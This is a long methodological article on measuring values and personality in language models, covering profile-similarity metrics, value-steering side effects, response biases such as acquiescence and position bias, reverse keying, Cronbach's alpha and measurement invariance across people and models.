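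A correlation between two profiles ignores their level and spread. It is also useless for a scale with two dimensions, because if each profile has unequal subscale scores, the correlation is exactly 1 when the same subscale is higher in both and −1 when it isn't. Gemini Pro 1.0, ChatGPT-0613 and the lay respondents all score higher on beneficence, so their profiles correlate perfectly. They differ mainly in spread, with a gap between the subscales of 4.17 points for Gemini, 1.75 for ChatGPT and 0.34 for lay people.

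### Seventy-five models and one similarity score

In *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) used profile similarity to compare people with 75 models released between March 2023 and December 2025. They first asked 11 models open questions about what it means for an AI system to function optimally, and sorted the answers into six themes. They then wrote two statements per theme for the main comparison. The 75 models and 376 US residents rated how important each statement was for AI, from 0 to 10. Each model rated every statement ten times.

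| Theme | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive capacity | 7.46 | 9.04 |
| Social good | 7.25 | 9.74 |
| Ethics and responsibility | 6.93 | 9.81 |
| Relational integration (trust and cooperation with users) | 6.88 | 8.83 |
| Performance | 6.73 | 9.24 |
| Agency | 3.55 | 1.79 |

The researchers first subtract each profile's own average from its scores, which removes level. They then compute the correlation $r$ between a model's profile and the average human profile, which they call shape similarity, and the root-mean-square difference between the two profiles (RMSE). Their composite, profile fidelity, is

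$$F = r \times \frac{1}{1 + \text{RMSE}}$$

The fraction on the right is the distance similarity, which is 1 when the centred profiles coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. Lau and colleagues multiply the two parts, so a model needs to do well on both to get a high total. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the joint oldest model, came first with 0.575, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.303. Most of the low-scoring models had profiles close in shape to the human one. The lowest quarter averaged 0.933 for shape similarity but only 0.314 for distance similarity, because these models made the gap between agency and everything else much larger than people did.

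Multiplying the two components can hide differences just as averaging can, because many combinations have the same product. Gemma 3 4B and Magistral Small 1.2 have nearly the same fidelity (0.469 and 0.474), but Gemma matches the human shape less well (0.832 against 0.967) and comes closer in distance (0.563 against 0.491). Gemma rates agency 3.0 points below the average of the other five themes, compared with 3.5 for people and 6.25 for Magistral. Lau and colleagues publish both components for every model, so readers can see such differences.

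The components are also flawed, because agency dominates them. The average ratings of people and models in the table correlate at 0.98 across all six themes, but at only 0.04 when agency is excluded. People put adaptive capacity first, for example, while models put it fourth. Four models, including Grok 4, gave agency 0 and every other theme 10 in all ten runs, yet each received a shape similarity of 0.983, among the highest in the study. The claim that most models reproduce the human ordering therefore means little more than that they put agency last. The agency statements also invite low ratings, since they describe an AI that works towards "self-chosen goals beyond its original programming" and sets its own purpose.

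A model can also have high fidelity without answering like a typical person. When the researchers scored each human respondent against the human average, the median was 0.317, and 56 of the 75 models scored higher. Individual people have idiosyncrasies that averaging removes, whereas a model's answers vary little between runs. The instructions also differed, with models rating the statements "as an AI model" and people "as an AI user". Lau and colleagues treat the composite as descriptive because nobody has yet tested whether it predicts how models behave.

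### Side effects of steering one value

Developers who want to strengthen or weaken one value often check only that value afterwards. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) measure how the other values change. Each of the 29,568 entries in their dataset places an action in a social scene. The action supports or violates one of 56 narrow values, which are grouped into Schwartz's ten. A model rates the action on a five-point scale, and Chen and Shen convert the rating to a score between −1 and 1, reversing the sign if the action violates the value. They do this before and after an intervention. The gain is the average change in the score for the value they are trying to alter.

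Average changes in the other values already show some side effects, but Chen and Shen also want to know whether values move together. For every value they record how much its score changes in each scene, and then they correlate these changes for each pair of values. If security tends to rise in the same scenes as tradition, the two are coupled. With $R_{uw}$ as the correlation between the changes in values $u$ and $w$, the tax for the whole system of ten values is

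$$\text{nVAT} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{u,w} R_{uw}^2}{10}}$$

The tax counts all coupling, whether or not the resulting changes are welcome. Chen and Shen regard any unplanned joint movement as a loss of control.

Most of the results come from steering four models with a few examples in the prompt. Similar gains came with different amounts of coupling, measured as a tax. When the researchers tried to reduce support for power, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a gain of 0.11 and a tax of 0.09, while GPT-4o-mini had a gain of 0.12 and a tax of 0.14. Conformity, tradition and security were often among the most strongly coupled values, even when the researchers were targeting a different value.

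The coupling between values was weak in absolute terms. The published figures are possible only if the sum excludes each value's correlation with itself, which is always 1. On that reading, a tax of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.04 between two values.

There is even less evidence about training than about prompting. Chen and Shen trained only one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and compare results in detail for only one target, reducing support for power. They tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They write that supervised fine-tuning produced the higher gain, but their table shows the reverse. Preference optimisation reached gains of up to 0.125, with a tax between 0.12 and 0.16. Supervised fine-tuning never exceeded a gain of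 0.029 and had a negative gain at four of six checkpoints, with a tax between 0.10 and 0.13. The more effective method thus tended to produce more coupling, though results from one small model cannot establish a general rule.

### Variation behind the averages

Even a full profile consists of averages. A model that rates every harm item 4 has the same harm score as one that gives 1 in half the situations and 7 in the other half, although users would experience the two very differently. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes each of 106 models by a distribution of profiles.

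They took 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and placed each in 625 situations. The situations combine five levels of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy ($5^4 = 625$), which makes about 150,000 queries per model. For a given situation, a model's score on value $k$ is

$$v_k = \sum_q w_{qk} \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,\phi_k(a)$$

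where $P(a \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $q$, and $\phi_k(a)$ is the number of points that answer earns. The weight $w_{qk}$ is 1 if the question counts towards the value, −1 if it counts against it and 0 if it is irrelevant. Each situation yields one profile on Schwartz's ten values, and the 625 profiles form a cloud with a centre and a dispersion.

Two models can be about equally far from the human average and still differ greatly in how much their answers vary across situations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B lie at distances of 0.64 and 0.68 from the average of the survey's human respondents, but their dispersions are 0.453 and 0.067. Sonnet's answers therefore depended far more on the situation, which a comparison of average distances would miss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models converge on a narrow core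 of values. That description does not fit every recent system, because Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 have the largest dispersions of the models they list individually.

To compare models with national populations, the researchers use the Wasserstein distance, which takes both centre and dispersion into account. For bell-shaped distributions on a single dimension, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, it is

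$$W^2 = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$$

The difference in means accounted for about 92% of the squared distance between models and people on all ten dimensions, so comparing only average profiles would have lost little. The spread around those averages matters more to someone who needs to know how a model will answer in a particular setting.

A large dispersion isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that gives security more weight when its prompt describes a community in danger may be responding sensibly. Dispersion is also a summary, so it can't show whether a model's profiles form one broad cluster or two tight clusters far apart.

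### Weights and thresholds

Total scores have a practical use when a company can license only one model and has to rank the candidates. If its managers choose by comparing profiles, they are still weighing the dimensions against one another, but nobody else can see how. With a published formula, critics can object that harm counts for too little, and the managers have to defend the weight or change it.

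Some rankings do not depend on the weights. In Marraffini and colleagues' results, Yi-6B scores 5.37 for beneficence and 3.72 for harm, both higher than ChatGPT-0613's scores, so its total is higher under any positive weights. When each of two models leads on one dimension, it helps to calculate the weight at which their ranking changes. Llama 3 70B has a higher total than Claude 3 Opus if beneficence receives more than about 52% of the weight, and a lower total if it receives less. A buyer who is unsure where to set that weight between 45% and 60% should treat the two models as tied.

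A total also has to suit its purpose. The utilitarianism total rises with both subscales because the theory implies both. A charity might instead want an adviser that cares about strangers and refuses to justify harm. It would then reverse the harm score by subtracting it from 8. With equal weights, Gemini Pro 1.0 then scores 6.1 and ChatGPT-0613 scores 4.9, although their utilitarianism totals were almost identical.

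Any such average lets a strength compensate for a weakness. Evaluators can instead set a minimum or maximum score for each dimension and reject any model that fails to meet one. Suppose the charity requires at least 4.0 for beneficence and at most 2.0 for harm. Gemini Pro 1.0 passes, but ChatGPT-0613 fails on harm, whatever its beneficence score.

Thresholds are more sensitive to measurement error when a score is near the limit. At temperature 0, Gemini's harm score was 2.34, so whether it passed would depend on a sampling setting. The chance of wrongly failing a model also grows with the number of dimensions. If an acceptable model has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each of ten thresholds, and the errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Evaluators can reduce this risk by setting thresholds only for dimensions on which a bad score would rule a model out, then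 ranking the models that pass by a weighted total.

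## Do the scores reflect values or habits of answering?

If agreement earns points on every item for a value dimension, a model that tends to agree, or to pick high numbers, will score high on that dimension whatever the items are about. Survey researchers have studied such habits in people for decades.

Agreement bias, or acquiescence, is a tendency to agree with statements or answer "yes" regardless of their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the effect in people. Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list or its label, such as "A" or "5". Social desirability bias is a tendency to give the answer that makes the respondent look good. Unlike the other two, it depends on the content of the item, because respondents sometimes look good by agreeing ("I help others") and sometimes by disagreeing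 ("I lose my temper easily").

Position bias can be large. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which examines how well models imitate demographic groups in surveys, reversed the order of the answer options in half of its runs. After the answers were converted back to a common scale from 0 to 1, the means for the two orders differed by about 0.20 because the models favoured later options. That gap would be 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers kept half of the answers in each order to cancel the effect.

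Position effects can also average out across a study and still change individual answers. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had a model choose between pairs of statements, with each pair shown in both orders, for two political science studies. The model leaned slightly towards the second statement in one study and had almost no lean on average in the other. Swapping the order changed its choice in 8.8% and 8.5% of cases, respectively. Repeating 493 identical requests changed the choice in only 1.4% of cases, so random variation between runs explains little of the order effect.

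A model's answer to a multiple-choice question can depend more on the letter labeling an option than on the option's position. Didenko and colleagues describe tests of older models by Zheng and colleagues, in which removing the letters made the models' choices much more even, while moving the letters to other positions changed little. Telling a model that the options were in random order did not remove the bias. Didenko and colleagues also cite a comparison that used GPT-4 as a judge. Its verdicts matched human ones slightly more often when researchers used a fixed budget to try different option orders (62.5%) than when they used it for repeated runs (60.9%).

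### Separating trait from bias

On an ordinary rating scale, where high numbers stand for agreement, a tendency to agree and a tendency to pick high numbers have the same effect. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat them as one response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item is about. In their model, the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ is

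$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait (their position on the dimension being measured), $b_i$ is their response bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. A higher trait value therefore raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, while a higher bias raises both.

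Over many items the noise averages out. Before any reverse scoring, the respondent's mean answers to forward-keyed items ($F$) and reverse-keyed items ($R$) are then

$$F = \theta + b, \qquad R = 2m - \theta + b$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates the bias, and adding them eliminates the trait:

$$\theta = m + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

Suppose a model answers a neuroticism scale from 1 to 5, where the midpoint is 3. Its mean is 4.2 on forward-keyed items such as "I worry about things" and 3.8 on reverse-keyed items such as "I keep my cool". Half the difference between these means is 0.2, so the trait score is 3.2, barely above the midpoint. Half their sum is 4.0, which is 1.0 above the midpoint, so the bias is 1.0. Using only the forward-keyed items would give a neuroticism score of 4.2, while using only the reverse-keyed items would give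 6 − 3.8 = 2.2.

Balanced keying (using equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items) gives the right score without this calculation. After reverse scoring, the bias raises half the item scores by 1.0 and lowers the other half by 1.0, so the overall mean is 3.2.

The same equations show whether the respondents in a group differ more in trait or in bias. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of $F$ and $R$ across respondents is $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$, the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. Dividing by the variance of either mean gives their correlation:

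$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in trait, and a correlation of +1 means that they differ only in bias.

### Fifty-six models and two human samples

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 chat models. Of these, 46 are open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten are proprietary models from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families. They presented each item in a new conversation at temperature 0. The inventory measures the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. They compared the models with 20,993 people who had answered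 the same items.

People who agreed more with the forward-keyed items agreed less with the reverse-keyed ones, with correlations from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 for agreeableness to 0.81 for extraversion. For example, models that agreed more strongly that they worry about things also tended to agree more strongly that they keep their cool. Response bias therefore accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Five models gave the same number for all 300 items, but the correlations were still between 0.55 and 0.74 without them.

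These percentages measure how much of the variation between respondents comes from bias, not how biased any one respondent is. Suppose the standard deviation of the bias is 0.4 among both models and people, but the standard deviation of the trait is 0.2 among models and 1.0 among people. Bias would then account for 80% of the variation between models and 14% of the variation between people, although bias varied equally in both groups. Developers who train their models towards similar personalities would produce this kind of result.

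Meyer and colleagues also examined the size of the bias. Among the 46 open models, larger ones had slightly less bias, but the relation was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models had less bias than the open ones. Compared with the median person, their bias was about the same for agreeableness and conscientiousness, about twice as large for openness and extraversion, and between these levels for neuroticism. Their forward-reverse correlations were also weaker than those of the open models, though still positive. Ten proprietary models are too few for firm conclusions, but these results suggest that better models have less response bias, though they still have some.

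The researchers then added 24 instruments that measure willingness to take risks, which 1,507 people had completed in an earlier study. Some are questionnaires and others are tasks, such as choosing between two gambles. In a task, reverse keying means labelling the risky gamble A in some problems and B in others. A respondent who likes risk will switch between the letters, while one who favours the letter B will keep choosing B.

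### Why a high alpha can mislead

The more reverse-keyed items an instrument had, the less consistent the models appeared. Across all 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items after reverse scoring, compared with −0.41 among people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' average correlation between items was 0.61, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which most researchers would take as good evidence of a reliable scale. On balanced instruments, the average fell to about zero, and alpha was sometimes negative.

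Alpha rises whenever items vary together, whatever the reason. If all $k$ items have the same variance and their average correlation is $\bar{r}$, the formula for alpha simplifies to

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

In a hypothetical ten-item scale, each item has a variance of 1, of which 0.1 comes from the trait, 0.5 from response bias and 0.4 from noise. If all ten items are forward-keyed, every pair shares the trait and the bias, so every correlation is 0.6 and alpha is 0.94. If five are reverse-keyed, the 20 pairs with the same keying still correlate at 0.6. In the other 25 pairs, the bias works in opposite directions, so the correlation is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The average correlation across all 45 pairs is then 0.04, and alpha is 0.32.

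The scale with the lower alpha is the better measure because the trait accounts for 71% of the variance in its total score, compared with 16% for the scale with an alpha of 0.94. A low alpha on a short balanced instrument is therefore only weak evidence that respondents do not differ in the trait, since response bias also lowers alpha. Of the statistics Meyer and colleagues report, the correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed means is a better guide than alpha.

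One objection is that reverse-keyed items often contain "not" or "never", which language models handle unreliably. When Meyer and colleagues removed the reverse-keyed items with negations from the personality inventory, the correlations changed by at most 0.08. They also varied whether they presented items separately or in sequence, read answers from the text or from the model's probabilities, and listed the options in normal or reversed order. In all ten conditions they tried, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and apparent consistency was −0.83 or stronger.

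### How item selection can manufacture a profile

If a fraction $p$ of the items on a scale is reverse-keyed, the respondent's expected score is

$$(1-p)(\theta + b) + p(\theta - b) = \theta + (1 - 2p)\,b$$

The model with a neuroticism of 3.2 and a bias of 1.0 scores 4.2 if no items are reverse-keyed, 3.7 if a quarter are, 3.2 if half are and 2.2 if all are. The choice of items could therefore make the same model look anxious or calm.

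Uneven keying can also create differences between dimensions. Suppose a model's true position is 3.2 on both loyalty and fairness, and its bias is again 1.0. If the loyalty subscale has only forward-keyed items and the fairness subscale is balanced, the model scores 4.2 for loyalty and 3.2 for fairness. Its profile then shows a preference for loyalty that comes entirely from how the researcher keyed the items.

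Meyer and colleagues calculated two profiles for each model on 14 of the instruments, one from the forward-keyed items and one from the reverse-keyed items. They summarised the disagreement between them in an index of average bias. The index averaged 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones, and ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 across individual models. It was 0.09 for the average human profile, but this understates the bias of most individuals, because people who lean towards agreement offset those who lean towards disagreement. The models' bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality inventory (0.30), possibly because personality tests are more common in training text.

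### Do models lean towards "yes" or "no"?

Meyer and colleagues found biases both towards and against agreement, although developers often train models to be agreeable to users. Each model's bias was fairly stable within an inventory but less so between questionnaires and tasks. The researchers conclude that a general tendency to please users does not explain the pattern.

Braun tested directly for agreement bias and reported the opposite, a tendency to answer "no". He gave five now-superseded models nine classification tasks based on legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question had a neutral version, such as "What kind of clause is this?" with the options "Valid" and "Void", and four yes-or-no versions. In English, asking "Is this clause valid?" instead of the neutral question produced between 31% and 203% more answers equivalent to "void", which here means "no". Braun found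 no clear pattern in German or Polish.

One version asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so that "no" meant the clause was valid. Braun found that four of the five models answered "no" here more often than they answered "void" to the neutral question, and one did so less often. He concluded that models lean towards "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. But the neutral answer that matches "no" here is "valid" or its equivalent, and all five models chose that more often than they answered "no".

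The logic of reverse-keyed items offers a more direct test. A consistent respondent answers "no" to exactly one of the questions "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so half of the answers to the two questions together should be "no". Braun's counts for the 3,394 English texts give these results:

| Model | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | Share of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
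| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 37% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,978 | 734 | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 837 | 1,605 | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,105 | 269 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 51% |

On this test, four models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o barely leans either way. The increase in "void" answers may instead reflect position bias in the neutral version, which always listed "valid" or its equivalent first. Braun's study shows that a small change of wording can alter many answers, but it does not establish that models generally tend to answer "no".

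### What each remedy removes

Besides adding reverse-keyed items, researchers can reverse the answer labels, so that 1 means strong agreement and 5 means strong disagreement. They can also replace ratings with forced choice, in which the respondent picks which of two statements fits better. The three methods remove different biases.

| Bias | Balanced reverse-keyed items | Reversed answer labels | Forced choice |
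|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Cancels | Remains | Removed, because there is no "agree" option |
| Position or label | Cancels | Cancels if half of the answers use each version | Remains unless each pair appears in both orders |
| Social desirability | Remains | Remains | Reduced if both statements are equally desirable |

Reversing the labels on every item does not help by itself. A model that tends to choose high numbers will then score low on every item instead of high, and the items will still seem consistent. Researchers need to average the scores from the original and reversed versions, as the Greatest Good Benchmark does. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the labels on half of the items in one questionnaire, which would be less work than writing new items, but nobody has tested this yet.

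Balanced keying cannot remove social desirability bias. A model that answers so as to appear calm will agree that it keeps its cool and disagree that it worries, just as a model with low neuroticism would. In Meyer and colleagues' equations, social desirability is therefore part of the trait, not the response bias, so even the remaining 10–19% of the variation between models may partly reflect differences in how favorably they describe themselves.

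Older models also showed evidence of this bias. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models 100 personality items in batches of different sizes. When they increased the batch from one item to 20, GPT-4's scores moved an average of 1.20 human standard deviations in the socially desirable direction. Given five items at once, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey had about the same effect as showing it five items at once. Reverse-keying all the items roughly halved the shift, which suggests that agreement bias was at most part of the cause.

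Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested forced choice as a remedy on nine newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 50 fictional personas with known Big Five scores and asked each model to answer as each persona, first honestly and then to make the best possible impression. With ordinary ratings, the second instruction significantly shifted every trait in the desirable direction in every model, 45 shifts in all. They then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs matched for desirability. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated each statement's desirability from 1 to 9, and the statements in a pair differed by at most 0.18. With these pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were significant.

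However, the forced-choice scores generally matched the personas' true profiles less closely than the scores from honest ratings did, though most of the correlations were still at least 0.50. Part of the difference may come from having only 30 answers instead of 60. The experiment also measures how far models can improve their image on request, not how much social desirability affects their usual answers.

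Forced choice also changes what a score means. If each choice gives a point to one dimension and withholds it from another, every respondent's points add up to the same total. A model that strongly endorses all the statements can then get the same scores as one that barely endorses any. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They are suitable for ranking dimensions within a respondent but not for comparing respondents. Okada and colleagues avoid this problem by using a statistical model instead of a simple count of choices. The model assigns each statement an underlying strength for each respondent and treats each choice as depending on the difference between the two statements' strengths.

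### Keying and bias in values questionnaires

Meyer and colleagues did not test any values questionnaire, so their figure of 81–90% should not be applied to values. Their personality and risk results differ, which suggests that the size of the bias depends on the topic. They also treated each model as a single respondent in its default state, so their results don't show how much bias appears when a model plays a persona. But their equations apply to any scale with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and show what a researcher loses when one kind is missing.

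The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has no reverse-keyed items, so agreeing with any of the nine raises the score. This includes the fourth harm item, which defends temporary political oppression and is quoted in *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*. One beneficence item calls it "morally wrong" to keep money that one does not need, but agreeing with it is still the utilitarian answer. Kahane and colleagues set out to include anti-utilitarian statements in their original pool, but the final scale has none.

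A model's score on each subscale is therefore its trait plus its bias, and the answers alone can't show how much comes from each. Suppose a model's true positions are 4.5 for beneficence and 2.5 for harm. With a bias of 0.8, it scores 5.3 and 3.3, for a nine-item total of 4.4. With a bias of −0.8, it scores 3.7 and 1.7, for a total of 2.8. Ranking models by total score could then partly rank them by their tendency to agree.

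An equal bias on both subscales cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the difference is 2.0 in both cases. Agreement bias therefore can't easily explain Gemini Pro 1.0's gap of 4.17 points between beneficence and harm, though it may have inflated the model's total. Social desirability could still explain the gap, since duties to help strangers sound admirable and torture does not. Forced choice would do little to resolve this, because a beneficence item and a harm item are rarely equally desirable.

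The Portrait Values Questionnaire has a similar structure, since rating oneself as more like the person described always raises the score for a value. *Teaching Values to Machines* uses it alongside a personality questionnaire with balanced keying, so only the personality scores have built-in protection against agreement bias. Schwartz's scoring method offers a different correction, which *AI and My Values* (2026) applies to human respondents on the revised version with 57 items and 19 values. The researchers subtract each respondent's average rating over all items from each value score. If the bias is the same for every value, it disappears:

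$$(\theta_k + b) - (\bar{\theta} + b) = \theta_k - \bar{\theta}$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the respondent's position on value $k$ and $\bar{\theta}$ is the average over all items. The correction fits Schwartz's view that the relative importance of values guides action. It also removes any real difference in overall level between respondents, so researchers can't use the corrected scores to show that one model holds all its values more strongly than another. On a scale with only two dimensions, such as the utilitarianism scale, only the gap between the two scores would remain, and researchers couldn't tell from it whether a model approves of torture.

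Subtracting the average rating does not remove social desirability bias either. Ye and colleagues cite research in which models avoided claiming less respectable values such as hedonism when asked directly, but revealed them in response to indirect prompts. The subtraction would not correct the hedonism score, because the bias lowers that score and not the others.

For the utilitarianism scale, the most direct solution to agreement bias would be to write reverse-keyed items. An older scale that Kahane and colleagues discuss includes the reverse-keyed item "It is never morally justified to cause someone harm." A reverse-keyed item must be the exact negation of the forward-keyed item. The opposite of "one is morally required to sacrifice a leg to save a life" is "one is not morally required to do so", not "it would be wrong to do so". A respondent who thinks the sacrifice is admirable but optional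 would reject both the original statement and the claim that the sacrifice is wrong, and this reasonable moral view would appear in the equations as a bias towards disagreement.

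## Do the dimensions found in people reappear in models?

Even a questionnaire free of response bias could measure something different in models than in people. Kahane and colleagues labelled five items "impartial beneficence" because people who agreed with one tended to agree with the others. That pattern may not hold in models. If models that endorse donating a kidney are no more likely than other models to endorse giving money away, the average of the five answers does not measure a single quality, and the label no longer fits. Before researchers use a human subscale on models, they need to check that its items group together in models too.

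### Conditions for comparing people and models

Scores from two groups can be compared only if the questionnaire measures the same quality in the same way in both, a property called measurement invariance. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) defines this to mean that two respondents with the same position on a dimension must have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists check this when they use a test from one human population in another.

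In the usual model, the answer to item $i$ in group $g$ is

$$x_i = \alpha_{ig} + \lambda_{ig}\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\xi$ is the respondent's position on the dimension, $\lambda_{ig}$ is the item's loading and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The intercept $\alpha_{ig}$ is the expected answer of a respondent whose position is zero. If models have an average position of $\mu_M$ and people of $\mu_P$, the difference between their average answers is

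$$\bar{x}_M - \bar{x}_P = (\alpha_{iM} - \alpha_{iP}) + \lambda_{iM}\,\mu_M - \lambda_{iP}\,\mu_P$$

Researchers want to know $\mu_M - \mu_P$, but they can infer it from the answers only if the two groups have the same intercepts and loadings. The right-hand side then reduces to $\lambda_i(\mu_M - \mu_P)$. Psychologists distinguish four levels of invariance, each adding a condition to the previous one.

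| Level | What must match in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Whether the groups have the same dimensions |
| Metric | Loadings | How the dimension relates to other measures |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average scores |
| Strict | Amount of noise in each item | The spread of scores |

Response bias can break scalar invariance by itself. If every model tends to give high ratings, models have higher intercepts than people even where the loadings match. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, requires at least scalar invariance before anyone compares the average scores of people and models. For ratings on a short scale, the usual equivalent is threshold invariance, which means both groups switch from one rating to the next at the same positions on the dimension.

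Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, give an example of an invalid comparison. On a questionnaire about malicious traits, with items such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt", GPT-3.5 scored significantly higher for sadistic cruelty than a sample of British adults. But GPT-3.5's answers did not share enough variance to support any factor, so the comparison failed at the configural level, and the higher average does not show that the model was unsafe. Its cruelty scores also behaved differently from human sadism, correlating at 0.40 with its scores for honesty and humility, whereas the correlation in people was −0.33.

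*Position* (2025) argues against evaluating AI with human tests. It concludes that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, if they have a personality at all.

### Four hundred runs and a hundred personas

Peereboom and colleagues compared 365 British adults with three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. All three models are now obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the study shows what can go wrong. Both the adults and the models completed the 42-item questionnaire on malicious traits and the 60-item HEXACO inventory, which measures six personality traits. The researchers collected 401 sets of answers from each model, varying the temperature at random between 0 and 1. After removing unusable answers, they had 399 sets from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 387 from GPT-4 and all 401 from GPT-4 Turbo.

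GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. For the other two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the researchers could analyse only HEXACO. The expected six-factor structure fitted the human answers poorly, with a CFI of 0.75, but the language models' results could not be interpreted, because the analysis produced impossible correlations above 1 between factors for GPT-3.5 and never reached a solution for GPT-4. Exploratory factor analysis then gave mostly sensible groups of items for people and mostly arbitrary ones for the models. For both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, a pattern that response bias would produce. Repeating the analysis at ten fixed temperatures gave no sensible structure either.

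Factor analysis detects only differences between respondents, so these failures do not show that the models lacked the traits. All 387 sets of answers from GPT-4 came from the same model, so any stable trait had the same strength in each. Correlations between items could come only from chance, changes in temperature and the influence of earlier answers on later ones. GPT-4 Turbo answered "not at all like me" to every sadism item in all 401 runs. A model with a firm aversion to cruelty would answer this way, but factor analysis cannot estimate a cruelty factor from identical answers.

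Peereboom and colleagues recognize that a model may be more like one individual than a population, but argue that malicious traits should still correlate negatively with honesty. This does not follow, since correlations within one individual can have the opposite sign from correlations between individuals. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but each typist makes more mistakes when hurrying.

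Sühr and colleagues gave a 60-item Big Five inventory to Llama 2 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To create differences between respondents, they had each model answer under 100 personas, which were short descriptions of fictional people with statements such as "I love to hike." The table shows the results when each conversation contained all the items. Alpha and the first two fit values are averages over the five traits.

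| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three sub-factors per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Asking each item in a new conversation did not improve fit in any of these cases. Because the factor models behind alpha and omega do not fit, Sühr and colleagues argue against interpreting either as reliability here, even though the language models' alphas would normally pass as good.

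The fit for the human data is also below the usual minimum of 0.95, and the last human figure comes from a different inventory. People and models differ more clearly when the analysis allows for each trait's narrower components, which improves the fit for people and worsens it for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree brings the human fit to about the acceptable level, but the calculation fails for the models. In people, the items for each trait load mainly on a component of their own, but none of the three models showed this pattern under any prompt.

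Neither team formally tested for invariance, which involves fitting one factor model to both groups and checking whether requiring equal loadings and intercepts worsens the fit. That test makes sense only if the model fits each group separately, and it did not. A hundred personas is also a small sample for 60 items, which tends to worsen the fit. The personas may also not have differed enough in the traits for the five factors to emerge, because details such as a liking for hiking have little bearing on how conscientious someone is.

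### Fifty models and one dominant component

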